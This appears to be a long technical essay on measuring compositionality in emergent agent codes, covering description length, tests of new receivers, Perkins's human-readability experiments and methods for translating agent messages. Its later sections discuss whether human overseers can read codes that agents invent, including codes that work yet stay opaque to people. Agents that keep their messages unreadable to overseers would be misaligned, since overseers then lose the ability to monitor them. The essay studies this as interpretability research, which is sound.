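The best model has the smallest total description length. If several models tie, the simplest is best. For a random string, the best model is nearly empty, so almost all the bits describe the details.

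Now divide an object into two parts. Let m₁ and m₂ be the best models of the parts and m the best model of the whole. The amount of new compositional structure is

K(m | m₁, m₂)

which is the number of bits needed to describe the model of the whole for someone who already has the models of the parts.

The paper explains this with computer programs, whose reusable functions correspond to the model. Suppose the same block of code occurs once in each half of a program. Turning it into a function would not shorten either half, but it would shorten the whole program, so the function counts as new structure. If the second half only reuses functions from the first, the result is close to 0. It is also close to 0 if the halves have nothing in common, because the whole program then needs only the functions that each half already has.

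We can apply this to the wrapped code with 25 colours and 25 shapes. Suppose an analyst has two samples of 40 messages each and knows the objects they describe. Listing one sample takes about 370 bits, fewer than the formula and its lists take, so the best model of either sample contains no formula. Listing all 80 messages would take 743 bits, while the complete rule-based description takes 576. The formula therefore shortens the description only when the samples are combined, and combining them creates several hundred bits of new structure. With two samples of 300 messages, the formula already shortens the description of each sample, so combining them adds almost no structure.

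The 2026 definition therefore identifies the point at which a rule first becomes worth having. The 2024 ratio measures how much a complete code gains from its rules, which is closer to what an analyst of agent codes usually wants to know. An analyst using the 2026 definition would also have to include the objects in the data, not just the messages. Otherwise, the measure would register any regularity among the symbols, even a meaningless alternation of odd and even symbols.

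Elmoznino and colleagues repeat the comparison for parts of parts to obtain a profile of structure at different scales. To test the definition, they searched for objects with new structure at every scale. One search evolved strings of 128 symbols from an alphabet of eight, starting with 10,000 random strings and running for 2,000 generations. The compressor described each string with replacement rules, such as A → 01 and B → AA, so B stands for 0101. For comparison, a second search maximised only the total complexity of the model.

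Over ten random seeds, the first search produced strings whose rules were more deeply nested, though fewer and shorter. Both searches used the same compressor, so the extra nesting must come from the reward for new structure. But the researchers measured the nesting with a closely related compressor, so it is unclear whether other methods would find the same hierarchy.

A similar experiment with 64 × 64 pixel images ran only three times per reward. The images favoured by the new measure had repeated shapes and a consistent palette, while the others often consisted of unrelated coloured bands. Elmoznino and colleagues concede that it is hard to judge objectively by eye whether such images contain a hierarchy. They did not apply the definition to agent codes.

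### How estimates can mislead

Because true complexity is uncomputable, failing to find a short description of a code proves very little, although finding one proves that the code has structure. Practical compression methods can still give useful estimates, as Elmoznino and colleagues argue, but each method detects only certain kinds of regularity.

With prequential coding, for example, if the network generalises from the wrapped code as poorly as Kharitonov and Baroni's receivers did, it will keep using extra bits to encode objects that it can't predict, and the score will stay near 1 instead of the 9 that the formula justifies. An estimate based on a neural network may therefore favour codes with one symbol per value, even though the definition doesn't.

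Elmoznino and colleagues acknowledge that estimates can be sensitive to the network, its training and the amount of data, particularly for C(Z), which they did not try to estimate for real networks. They suggest that methods restricted to simple functions might be more stable. They see an advantage in defining the measure abstractly, because it can then be estimated in many ways that balance flexibility and stability differently. For an agent code, it makes sense to try several estimators, including a search through explicit formulas, and keep the shortest description. Its length must then include the bits that identify the chosen method.

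The choice of description language causes a similar problem. Elmoznino and colleagues call this concern overblown, since the difference between two languages has a fixed limit and reasonable languages should give similar results. That reply works for large codes. For small ones, the fixed limit can exceed the length of the whole code. The rules above use so few different characters that 4 bits per character would be enough, and with only five colours and five shapes, this change reverses the result:

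| Code, five colours and five shapes | Total at 8 bits per character | Total at 4 bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic | 164 | 140 |
| Trivial | 87 | 55 |
| Wrapped, numbering stated | 197 | 117 |

Listing the wrapped code's 25 messages takes fewer bits than stating its rule when each character counts as 8 bits, but more when each counts as 4. With 25 colours and 25 shapes, the same change reduces the wrapped code's total from 576 to 488 bits, while the holistic code stays above 5,800. An analyst should therefore test small codes in more than one description language and disregard differences of a few dozen bits.

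The 2026 definition adds further choices. Its estimates are not formal limits on the true quantities, and the paper does not test how stable the scores are across compressors. The result also depends on how we divide the object. The paper conjectures that the natural division is the one with the largest total of new structure.

### Short rules that do not help a reader

A code can have a short description that no receiver could exploit. Researchers usually draw the messages of a holistic code with a pseudo-random generator, which produces random-looking numbers from a formula and a starting value. A simple generator and a shuffling routine might take 100 characters, or 800 bits. The code's true complexity would then be far below the 4,909 bits needed for a list, even though no practical compressor would detect the pattern in its messages. The compressor's overestimate is useful here, because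 the formula does not give colours and shapes separate contributions to the messages.

A short description may not make a code easier for a person to read, either. Elmoznino and colleagues call a representation compositional if a simple function of parts can reproduce it, even if nobody knows the function. They also stress that the sentences in W do not belong to any human language. To read the wrapped code, a person would need 50 dictionary entries, the numbers assigned to the 50 colours and shapes, and two calculations modulo 25 for every message. To read the trivial code, they would need only the 50 dictionary entries. The 280-bit difference between the two descriptions is a poor guide to how much harder the wrapped code is to read.

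## Testing whether new learners can extend the code

A short rule is of little use to a learner that can't find it, so the experimenter tests directly whether a new learner can. The experimenter stops training the sender, records its messages and trains a new receiver from scratch on most of the objects. The receiver must then decode messages about combinations it hasn't seen, such as a blue circle when it has seen only blue squares and red circles. The experimenter measures its accuracy on these combinations and counts how many passes through the training data it needed to learn the familiar ones.

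The receiver has to be new because the original one adapted to the sender as the code developed. In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, Chaabouni and colleagues trained three types of new receiver on codes that had let the original agents communicate at least 80% of new combinations. For recurrent networks of the original size (500 hidden units), accuracy on new combinations had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the code's positional disentanglement (posdis). The correlation was 0.55 for recurrent networks with 50 units and 0.50 for a feed-forward network, which takes in the whole message at once. Although all the codes had worked for their original receivers, some were easier than others for new receivers to extend.

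### What a pass and a failure can show

A receiver that has only memorised its training messages has to guess at a new one, so high accuracy on new combinations is good evidence that the code has regularities and that the receiver found some of them. Low accuracy could mean that the code has no rule, that the receiver can't represent the rule, that it memorised the training messages before finding the rule, or that the training data lacks something it needs.

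Learning speed is weaker evidence, because a network with enough capacity and time can learn an arbitrary list. Slow learning doesn't prove that a code lacks rules either. Gilberti and colleagues' receivers learned neither the random code nor the rule-governed overlapping code within 100 passes.

### One code, different tasks

Kharitonov and Baroni showed that the results depend heavily on what the receiver has to output. Their full results for the plain and wrapped entangled codes cover three tasks and two standard recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs, each with 100 hidden units. The figures below are averages over 20 random seeds and show the accuracy on new combinations, followed in brackets by the number of passes the receiver needed to learn the training set perfectly.

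| Receiver and code | Colour and shape | Difference and sum | Other mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, plain | 97% (5) | 6% (20) | 0% (30) |
| LSTM, entangled | 8% (20) | 97% (6) | 0% (27) |
| GRU, plain | 97% (6) | 6% (57) | 0% (94) |
| GRU, entangled | 10% (37) | 97% (6) | 0% (92) |

Where accuracy reached 97%, each output depended on one symbol, so the receivers needed only a 31-entry dictionary for each position. In all other cases, they had to combine the two symbols by modular arithmetic. They still learnt their training sets perfectly, but barely generalised beyond them.

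The entangled code did as well as the plain one, but only in a task that never required the receiver to work out colour or shape. Auersperger and Pecina (2022), in *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, point out that any one-to-one transformation would give this result. If a sender scrambles the objects arbitrarily and the task is to output the scrambled version, the receiver only has to copy, so even a holistic code would pass. They add that the useful properties of the world recur across tasks, which is why languages have a word for water but none for "water and the wind is blowing".

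This objection limits what we can conclude from the 97% about the entangled code. The analyst has to choose the outputs for a reason that doesn't depend on the messages, such as what the receiver needs in the game. Difference and sum are acceptable alternatives because, unlike an arbitrary scrambling, they are short formulas in the known attributes. Kharitonov and Baroni also did not test a holistic code, so we can't tell whether 8% is better than a receiver would score with no rule to learn.

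In their second experiment, the sender described points in a circle by two coordinates, each rounded to one of 100 values. In one version, it first rotated the axes by 45 degrees, so each symbol depended equally on both original coordinates. The receiver still had to recover the original coordinates, and it learnt the two codes about equally well, on new points as well as familiar ones. Kharitonov and Baroni explain that a network's final linear layer can learn one rotation as easily as another. An entangled code can therefore be as easy to learn as a plain one, even when the task is to recover the original attributes.

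### Why the non-trivial codes failed

Korbak and colleagues got much worse results with their hand-written codes. They trained receivers on 80% of the derivations and tested them on the rest. The receiver, a single-layer LSTM followed by a two-layer network, always had to recover the original derivation. Training stopped after 100 passes, or earlier if the receiver got every training example right. Averaged over five seeds, accuracy on new derivations was low for the negation, context-dependent, entangled, diagonal and rotated codes. Korbak and colleagues suggest that the receiver lacked capacity, and that receivers need more capacity, stronger inductive biases, or both for non-trivial codes.

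Lack of capacity is an unlikely reason in the case of the rotated code, whose symbols are s₁ = c − s and s₂ = c + s for colour c and shape s. Suppose the receiver gives each possible colour k the score

k(s₁ + s₂) − k² = c² − (k − c)²

The score is highest when k = c. Each symbol contributes to it separately, so a receiver that only adds contributions could decode the colour, and replacing s₁ + s₂ with s₂ − s₁ gives the shape. A network with several layers should be able to represent this easily. The entangled code was very probably the rotated code with its symbols renamed, so the same applies to it. It also applies to the diagonal code. If s₁ and s₂ now stand for that code's symbols and the values run from 0 to 24, the colour is min(s₁, 24) − s₂ and the shape is max(s₁ − 24, 0) + s₂, so each symbol again contributes separately.

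The rotated code also turns the axes by 45 degrees, as in the experiment with coordinates, where receivers did well. The form of the output probably explains the different results. Kharitonov and Baroni's receivers produced numbers, and the penalty grew with the distance from the right answer, so training taught them the order of the values. Korbak and colleagues' receivers chose among 25 unordered colours and 25 unordered shapes, and got no credit for near misses. The entangled and diagonal codes also rely on the order of the values, so the same explanation fits them.

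For the context-dependent code, the test is at fault. When only colour matters, the sender uses the same message for every blue object, but the receiver still had to output the shape, about which the message contains no information. If the three needs (colour, shape and both) are equally frequent and there are 25 values of each attribute, the highest possible accuracy for whole derivations is

1/3 + 2/3 × 1/25 = 36%

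In the game this code comes from, the receiver would not need the missing attribute.

The negation code has too little data. It has only two shapes, so even with 25 colours there are just 50 objects, 10 of them for testing. For any test object, there is a 9/49 (18%) chance that the other object of the same colour is also in the test set, in which case the receiver has never seen the symbol for that colour.

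Limited capacity is also a doubtful explanation for why a wrapped code is harder to decode. Kharitonov and Baroni's receivers stored about 770 messages perfectly, so they did not lack capacity, and more of it could even have made memorising easier. Galke and Raviv (2024), in *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks*, note that neural networks usually have enough parameters to memorise unstructured codes. They also warn against cutting the number to the minimum, because the surplus helps networks learn. The other half of Korbak and colleagues' explanation, "stronger inductive biases", is better, because a receiver biased towards modular arithmetic over lists would be more likely to find the rule.

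### A stricter split

Auersperger and Pecina argue that random splits are too easy for compositionality to make a difference. Their objects had two attributes with 100 values each, and they made the value 0 very rare in training. The training set contained (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and 90% of the pairs without a 0. One test used the remaining pairs without a 0, and a stricter test used the other 196 pairs with a 0.

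They first trained receivers on a hand-written code with one symbol per value, doubling some symbols to vary the message length. A standard receiver with 500 hidden units decoded all the ordinary new pairs but only 44% of the pairs with the rare value. One with 100 units decoded 81% of the rare-value pairs, which is further evidence that the errors aren't simply due to a shortage of capacity. A receiver with an attention mechanism, which learns which symbols to use for each output, got 100% on both tests.

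Then they let pairs of agents invent their own codes, with 20 runs for each architecture:

| Agents | Ordinary new pairs | Pairs with rare value | Posdis | Topsim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91% | 0% | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Attention-based | 98% | 42% | 0.71 | 0.83 |

Every run that succeeded on the rare value had high posdis or topsim, but some runs with high scores failed. Auersperger and Pecina conclude that compositionality is necessary but not sufficient for good generalisation. Chaabouni and colleagues had concluded almost the reverse. They found that codes with a posdis as low as 0.02 generalised to more than 98% of new combinations in their random split, and that 90% of codes with a posdis above 0.5 generalised well.

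The two results are compatible because a receiver in the random split has seen every value about 90 times, while the stricter split also requires it to learn a value from three examples. This tests a different skill in each kind of code. In a plain code, the receiver must learn one rare symbol, whereas in a wrapped code (which would need an odd number of values), every symbol is familiar from other objects and only the output is rare.

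"Necessary" is also too strong because Auersperger and Pecina computed posdis and topsim on the messages for pairs with the rare value, which also determine the accuracy. A sender that describes the rare value inconsistently therefore lowers both the scores and the accuracy. The absolute scores are also hard to interpret. One of the two values in these pairs is always 0, so each position carries information about both attributes, and even a perfect plain code would get a posdis of only about 0.77. Finally, the attention mechanism favours codes with one symbol per value, and Auersperger and Pecina did not test it on a hand-written entangled code.

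In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) recommend Hadley's (1994) scale for judging splits. Weak systematicity means handling new combinations of words when each word has already occurred in its position during training. Quasi-systematicity extends this to embedded clauses. Strong systematicity means handling a word in a position where it never occurred during training. By this standard even the stricter split tests only weak systematicity, because 0 occurs in both positions during training. A game with colours and shapes can't test more than weak systematicity, since a colour never takes the place of a shape. A game about pairs of objects could, if the experimenter used some colours only for the first object during training.

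The number of objects matters as well as the split. Chaabouni and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.86 between the number of possible objects and accuracy on new ones. The effect remained when they kept the number of training examples the same and varied only the range of combinations.

### Right answers without the rule

Vegner and colleagues distinguish two kinds of systematicity. A system has behavioural systematicity if it behaves correctly on new combinations, and representational systematicity if its internal states have parts that it recombines by rule. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that human systematicity requires structured representations. Most tests of neural networks measure only behaviour, and a network can often behave correctly without them.

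The wrapped code allows such a shortcut. Each first symbol occurs exactly once with each colour, and so does each second symbol. A receiver could therefore rule out every colour it has already seen with either symbol of a new message and guess among the rest. If there are 31 colours and the receiver trains on a random four fifths of the objects, about 1.2 wrong colours remain on average, and it names the right colour 58% of the time. Training on nine tenths raises this to 86%. The method uses no modular arithmetic and would work just as well on an irregular table in which each symbol occurs once with each colour. Kharitonov and Baroni's networks evidently didn't find this shortcut, but a more capable learner might.

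Vegner and colleagues give a real example in which a Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, learnt to predict the turns of taxi journeys in Manhattan extremely well. But it had also learnt impossible roads, and its share of valid routes dropped dramatically when the experimenters forced it to make detours. Failures can also mislead. In another experiment they describe, researchers could read the relevant variables from a Transformer's internal activity, but the network did not use them on unfamiliar tasks. It succeeded only after the researchers added a second network that took those variables as input.

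After finding colour in a receiver's internal activity, the analyst therefore also has to change that activity and check that the output changes as the rule predicts. A simpler intervention is to alter the message, as Chaabouni and colleagues did with a code that had three-symbol messages. When they kept the third symbol in place and shuffled the other two among messages, the original receiver still got the first attribute right 89% of the time. When they shuffled only the first symbol, the receiver got both attributes right for 61% of messages, so the first symbol resolved ambiguities in the other two.

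Freeborn's argument about lost signals relies on the same idea, that a receiver that understands the parts should keep the information in the remaining parts. But this test can't distinguish a wrapped code from a holistic one, because shuffling either symbol of a wrapped code destroys all information about colour and shape, even for a receiver that applies the formula perfectly.

### Larger learners

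*What makes a language easy to deep-learn?* (Galke, Ram and Raviv, 2023) comes closest to a test with a large model, though the model was GPT-3.5, which is several generations behind OpenAI's current language models. The study used ten languages that people had invented in group experiments to describe moving shapes. Some languages had unrelated labels for related scenes, while others reused parts of labels, as in *fest-ii* and *fest-ui*. Human learners, 1,000 small recurrent networks and GPT-3.5 all extended the more structured languages more systematically.

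This experiment doesn't show what would happen with entangled codes. The learners had to invent labels for new scenes, for which no correct label existed, so Galke and colleagues scored the learners by the correlation between differences in meaning and differences in labels. They measured the structure of the original languages in much the same way. Even a learner that extended the wrapped code perfectly would score around or below 0.

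In *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026), agents see through DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model, and describe two invisible physical properties with two symbols. Posdis exceeded 0.4 in 43 of 80 runs, and these runs averaged 79.3% accuracy on unseen combinations, significantly more than the others. The effect size is moderate (0.59). If accuracy is normally distributed with equal variance in both groups, a random run with high posdis would have higher accuracy than a random run with low posdis about two times in three. The paper calls the remaining runs holistic, but a posdis below 0.4 can't establish that, because the wrapped code scores 0 without being holistic.

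Nobody appears to have repeated Kharitonov and Baroni's comparison with a large model. Bailey and colleagues write that Transformers are underexplored in this field, which relies heavily on small models. Chaabouni and colleagues tried to adapt Transformers to their game but did not succeed.

### A minimal protocol

1. Stop training the sender, record its messages and choose the outputs before training any receiver. If the sender leaves out what the receiver doesn't need, score only what the message is supposed to convey.
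2. Use a random split in which every value still occurs in the training set, and repeat it with 80%, 50% and 20% of the objects for training. A receiver that relies on elimination needs most of the table, while one that has found the rule should need far less. Add a split with a rare value and, if the game allows it, one in which a familiar value appears in a new role.
3. Train the same receivers on a plain code, a wrapped code, a holistic code and shuffled versions of the agents' own code, all of the same size. If a receiver fails on the wrapped code, its failure on the agents' code is no evidence against an entangled rule.
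4. Use several types of learner: a recurrent network in a small and a large size, a feed-forward network, a network with attention, and a model that can combine values by multiplication, such as the rule with points on a circle that fits the wrapped code. Give each one the same chance to learn the training set, and report whether it did.
5. Train at least 20 receivers of each type with different random seeds, on codes from several independently trained senders. If a learner finds the rule in a fifth of its runs, five runs will miss it completely about a third of the time, and 20 runs only about 1% of the time.
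6. Report every run as well as the average. Auersperger and Pecina's average of 42% described few of their runs, since most had an accuracy near 0, a half or 1, depending on whether the agents could convey the rare value in neither position, one or both.

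## Testing whether a person can read the code

Even when a new receiver extends a code perfectly, the people who supervise the agents may not know what any message means. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) notes that people who monitor agents want to know why the agents make certain decisions, which would be much easier if they understood the messages. Whether they can understand them depends partly on the code and partly on what else they have to work with.

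### What the reader has to work with

An unaided person sees only the messages, and no code can be read from its messages alone. With five colours and five shapes, the plain code (a digit for colour, then a digit for shape) uses each of the 25 possible two-digit messages exactly once, and so does the wrapped entangled code. If all objects are equally frequent, a log of one sender's messages looks just like a log of the other's. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) compares the task to linguistic fieldwork among an alien race. The reader doesn't know where words begin and end or what they refer to, and can't assume that the universals of human language apply.

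A reader with paired examples sees each message next to the situation it describes. In the plain code with 31 colours and 31 shapes, 31 well-chosen pairs are enough for a complete dictionary. In the wrapped code, the number of pairs needed depends on whether the reader thinks of the right kind of rule. Suppose the reader knows the numbers assigned to the colours, shapes and symbols, and suspects that each symbol has the form αc + βs + γ modulo 31. Three suitable pairs determine the constants for both symbols, and a few more can confirm them. A reader who never thinks of modular arithmetic has to collect all 961 entries separately.

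A person with a trained translator reads sentences in their own language, so they don't need a theory of the code. They still need a way to know whether the translation is right.

### People and networks on the same kinds of code

Perkins (2021), in *Neural Networks Can Understand Compositional Functions That Humans Do Not*, tested people with paired examples and compared them with networks. He started from a plain grammar, in which each value has a word of several letters, and transformed it in several ways:

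- CONCAT is the plain grammar, with the words in a fixed order. If red is *adaa* and box is *ccad*, a red box is *adaaccad*.
- PERM rearranges the letters of every message in the same way.
- PROJ turns the message into a list of zeros and ones, multiplies it by a random matrix, and takes the highest-scoring letter in each position.
- ROT replaces each letter with the running total of the letters so far, modulo the size of the alphabet.
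- SHUFDET keeps the words whole, but the value of one attribute determines their order.
- HOL gives every object a random message.

ROT is closely related to the wrapped entangled code. With the 26 letters of the alphabet numbered from a = 0, ROT turns *redcir* (a red circle) into *rvyaiz* and *blucir* (a blue circle) into *bmgiqh*. The first three letters still identify the colour, but "circle" is *aiz* after red and *iqh* after blue. Subtracting each letter from the next recovers the original words.

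Perkins trained networks as senders to write 20-letter messages, using a four-letter alphabet, for 100,000 objects with five attributes. He counted the training steps a network needed to get 80% of the letters right, divided this by the number it needed for CONCAT, and stopped at a ratio of 20.

The people played a game called "Secret Spy Codes" on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They saw a coloured shape and typed its code. A training panel let them look up the codes for every object except three combinations of colour and shape, and the game tested whether they could work out those three. One version had three colours and three shapes with random two-letter words, and the other had five of each with English abbreviations such as *tri* and *grn*. After Perkins excluded players who scored below 50 points (typing the same answer throughout earned about 41), each grammar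 had between 15 and 21 players in each version.

| Grammar | Training time, LSTMs | Training time, Transformers | People, English abbreviations | People, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCAT | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| PERM | 0.9–1.0 | 1.0–1.1 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| PROJ | 1.9–2.2 | 2.2–2.5 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| ROT | 4.6–7 | 10–10.4 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| SHUFDET | 1.4–1.6 | 2.0–2.1 | 0.7 | 0.06 |
| HOL | over 20 | over 20 | – | – |

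The last two columns show the share of the three new codes that people typed correctly. Only CONCAT and PERM counted as compositional under the standard scores, including topsim and posdis.

ROT is the best evidence that a code can follow a short rule and still be unreadable to people. The 21 players of its English version got almost none of the new codes right. Networks did learn it, but senders took five to ten times as long as on CONCAT, so the word "easily" in Perkins's abstract is generous for them. Receivers, which have to read the code as an overseer would, did better. Perkins gave them only the training time they needed to reach 95% on CONCAT, and seven of the eight types he tested in the basic setting reached between 83% and 96% on ROT. On the random code they reached about 10%, no better than guessing.

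PROJ is much weaker evidence. In effect, each value adds a score to every letter in every position, and the letter with the highest total is used. This is the kind of additive rule that linear tree reconstruction error can fit. In the networks' game, 4,000 scores generate two million letters, so the rule is worth learning. The random-word version for people has 96 scores, and players could see only six messages of four letters each. No learner could have determined the scores from so little data, so the players' failure does not show a human limitation.

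Perkins introduces SHUFDET as the reverse case, a grammar that people can understand but neural models cannot. In his results, however, both LSTMs and Transformers learned SHUFDET faster than PROJ or ROT, and only the simple feed-forward networks had serious trouble with it. The comparison with people was also uneven, because the networks' messages had five words, which allow 120 orders, while the people's messages had two words, which allow only two. Players just had to notice that some messages put the colour first and others the shape.

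People could follow SHUFDET only when the words were English abbreviations. With random words they failed on nearly everything, including CONCAT, where they got one new code in five right. A casual reader can therefore fail to understand a code even when it has one word per value in a fixed order. The random-word version is more relevant to an overseer, because agents don't invent codes out of English abbreviations.

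Some of these failures may come from lack of practice. The game started with two combinations and added another every eight examples. Players could speed this up, but at the default pace they would have seen fewer than half of the 25 combinations in the English version's 50 examples. A typical game took 14 to 30 minutes. Players also had to write messages in the code, and someone who can't write a message may still be able to read one.

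The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than the paper's title: some codes that small networks can learn are opaque to people who spend half an hour on them without a formula. It doesn't show that these people would still fail with more time, instruction or a hint about arithmetic. The networks were small even for 2021, most with fewer than 600,000 parameters, and Perkins scored them on their training data but scored people on new combinations. No one seems to have directly repeated the human part of the experiment. A better design would follow Galke and colleagues, who gave networks and human learners the same stimuli in the same order, with the same feedback and tests.

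Other research suggests that people can learn to read some codes with non-trivial composition. In *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions* (2019), nonsense words such as "fep" and "kiki" acted as functions on other words. Participants saw two examples of each function and then had to carry out new instructions, some of which combined functions. *Compositional learning of functions in humans and machines* (2024) used visual functions whose combined effect depends on order and context, and people mostly combined them correctly. Unlike running totals modulo 26, functions like these resemble things people do in ordinary language.

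### Matching words to concepts

An overseer with labelled examples can use a program to build the dictionary. In *Concept-Best-Matching*, Carmeli, Belinkov and Meir (2024) propose a method that pairs each agent word with at most one human concept. The method uses games with several targets, like Mu and Goodman's, where every message is labelled with a phrase such as "red triangle".

In their small example, the sender uses w₁ w₂ for "blue triangle" and w₂ w₃ for "red triangle". The program counts how often each word occurs with each concept:

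| | blue | red | triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| w₂ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| w₃ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

It then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. Here, w₁ goes with blue, w₂ with triangle and w₃ with red, for a total of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. The score divides this total by the highest possible one:

CBM = total of the best pairing / sum over messages of max(number of words, number of concepts)

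Both messages have two words and two concepts, so the score is 4/4 = 1.

Real agent codes did much worse. Carmeli and colleagues tested codes for shapes, which involved 17 concepts, and for artificial objects, which involved 50. The best code scored 0.73, in a game where every phrase was a single concept. Its topsim was only 0.07, so anyone relying on topsim alone would have missed a fairly good dictionary. When phrases had four concepts, the codes for the artificial objects scored 0.23 and 0.24, although the agents classified 77% and 63% of the candidates correctly. The pairing also shows which concepts have no word and which words occur with several concepts.

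The wrapped entangled code gets the lowest score possible under this method for a code with ten symbols and two different symbols per message. With five colours, five shapes and separate symbols for the two positions, every symbol occurs once with every colour and once with every shape. All the counts are 1, so every complete pairing has a total of 10. The highest possible total is 50, which makes the score 0.2. As with conflict count, an arbitrary list will almost always score higher. The method would also classify the remaining 80% as ambiguity, even though every message identifies exactly one object.

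The score for a context-dependent code depends on what the labels list. Suppose the receiver is equally likely to need the colour, the shape or both. The score is 1 if the labels list only what the receiver needs, but it falls to 0.67 if they always list both colour and shape, even though the dictionary is just as good. The method can't handle operators, since an exclamation mark that means "not" has no concept of its own to pair with, and Carmeli and colleagues used only phrases that join concepts with "and".

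A later paper used the score to check a training method designed to produce readable codes. Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2026), in *CTD*, short for composition through decomposition, first train the agents on targets that share a single concept, such as a blue circle and a blue square. The agents store what they learn in a codebook, a fixed set of vectors that serve as words. They then describe whole objects with several words from the codebook. The results for combinations that did not occur in training were as follows:

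| Data | Accuracy | CBM | Posdis | Bosdis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial objects, 50 concepts | 100% | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| Coloured shapes, 17 concepts | 99% | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.84 |
| Pairs of handwritten digits | 81% | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Images like QR codes, 50 concepts | 95% | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The first code has a perfect dictionary, but its posdis is near 0 because its word order does not follow the order of the attributes. Perfect scores are possible here partly because the researchers chose human concepts for the first stage, gave the agents exactly as many words as there were concepts, and set the message length to match the phrases. An overseer who receives a finished system, rather than designing its training, can't make these choices.

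The last row is close to an example of a code that works on new cases without being readable. The images contain the same kind of information as the artificial objects, and the agents handled new combinations well, but their words did not correspond to the concepts. The agents may have used an entangled code for the 50 concepts, or they may have described patterns of black and white squares and never represented the concepts. A reader can't tell which from the score, and would need a different tool for each case.

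### Translating whole messages by the beliefs they cause

Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, do not look for words inside a message. They treat an agent's message and an English phrase as equivalent if both would lead a listener to believe the same things about the speaker's situation. Let xₐ be what the speaker sees and x_b what the listener sees. The belief that message z causes is

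β(z, x_b) = p(xₐ | z, x_b)

and the mismatch between z and a candidate translation z′ is

q(z, z′) = average of D(β(z, x_b) ‖ β(z′, x_b))

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the two beliefs are identical and grows as they move apart. The average covers situations in which the speaker is likely to use the messages. The translator chooses the phrase with the smallest mismatch.

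Andreas and colleagues match messages by what listeners come to believe rather than by what they do, because a false translation can produce the right action. In their example, calling a hexagon a shape with "few" sides makes the listener pull the correct lever but leaves the listener with the wrong idea of what the speaker saw. They also prove that translations that match beliefs closely lose little performance. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the mismatch is at most D, a rational listener loses at most √(2D) in average reward. This bound is useful only for very good translations, since a mismatch of 0.02 already allows a loss of 0.2, and one of 0.5 allows a total loss.

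The method worked better in simple games than in complex ones. For colours and pictures of birds, it did better than both random translation and an ordinary translation criterion. In a driving game, two cars that could not see each other had to avoid a collision. A simulated human read a translated message and chose which of two situations the agent had been in. It chose correctly 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random translations and 77% for messages written by people. The simulation matched real people's judgements in 77% of cases, so these figures are only a rough guide to what an overseer would understand.

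This method can handle entangled codes because it translates each message as a whole. In the wrapped code with five colours and five shapes, the message 1 2 makes a listener certain of a red triangle, so it matches the phrase "red triangle". However, the reader gets an entry for each message and never learns the rule. The translator also picks from a fixed list of phrases that people have used, and Andreas and colleagues leave the composition of messages to future work. An analyst who has a model of the sender can still compute the belief for an unrecorded message by checking which situations would make the sender produce it.

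The method also handles context well, which enters the formula as x_b. In Steinert-Threlkeld's Extremity Game, a message for "largest" identifies a different circle in every round, as does the English word, so the two beliefs change together and the mismatch stays low. A wrong translation such as "the dark one" might fit in a few rounds, but its average mismatch over contexts would be higher.

### Translating without paired examples

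Recent work removes the need for labels and for examples of people playing the same game. In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) trained agents to identify a photograph among ten candidates, using six-symbol messages from a vocabulary of 64. They further trained an English language model on the agents' messages, then had it translate back and forth between the messages and a separate collection of English image captions. The model never saw a message paired with its caption.

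BLEU scored each translation from 0 to 100 by the word sequences it shared with the five captions that people had written for the photograph. Average scores for the four versions of the game ranged from 6.1 to 9.2. Messages from untrained agents scored 0.07, and Chinese captions translated by the same method scored 5.65. The translations usually conveyed the main subject but sometimes added objects that weren't there, such as a mouse in one scene.

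The comparison with untrained agents makes the translations look better than they are, because a fluent caption for the wrong photograph would also share some phrases with the correct caption. The translations look weaker on a second measure, which uses a model to rate how well a text fits an image. They scored between 0.18 and 0.19, compared with 0.15 for the untrained agents and 0.29 for human captions, so they closed less than a third of the gap. Shuffling the translations among the photographs would show how much of the BLEU score comes from fluency alone.

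The experiment also provides little evidence about new messages. Only 1% to 7% of the test messages, depending on the game, had not occurred in training, and Levy and colleagues conclude that the agents relied largely on memorised messages. An overseer could therefore get similar results from a good list of messages and their meanings, even if the code followed no rules.

In one analysis, posdis and bosdis correlated negatively with the usual translation scores, while adjusted mutual information between messages and concepts correlated positively. Levy and colleagues suggest that codes with high disentanglement scores may carry more detail, which makes them harder to translate.

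For an entangled code, translation without pairs can work only if some situations are more common than others. When all colours and shapes are equally frequent and independent, the plain and wrapped codes produce the same collection of messages, so a translator can't work out which message means a red triangle, however much text it has in either language. In photographs, surfboards tend to appear with waves and giraffes with grass, and a translator can use these associations. If the code also depends on context, the translator can't recover that dependence unless it is given the context. This problem did not arise in Levy and colleagues' games, because the sender saw only the target and could not adapt its message to the other candidates.

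### Could an overseer learn a lawful code?

The optimistic argument is that any code with a short rule can be learned from enough pairs of messages and situations. Once someone has found the formula, a computer can apply it, so the overseer doesn't have to do modular arithmetic in their head. A code that looks unreadable in Perkins's game would then be about as readable as a simple cipher.

This argument assumes that the overseer has a record of the situation behind each message. In an experiment, the program that generates the objects records each one. In other settings, the sender may respond to a camera image, an internal state or something that happened several steps earlier, and the log may not contain it. An overseer is likely to care most about rare situations but will have the fewest examples of them.

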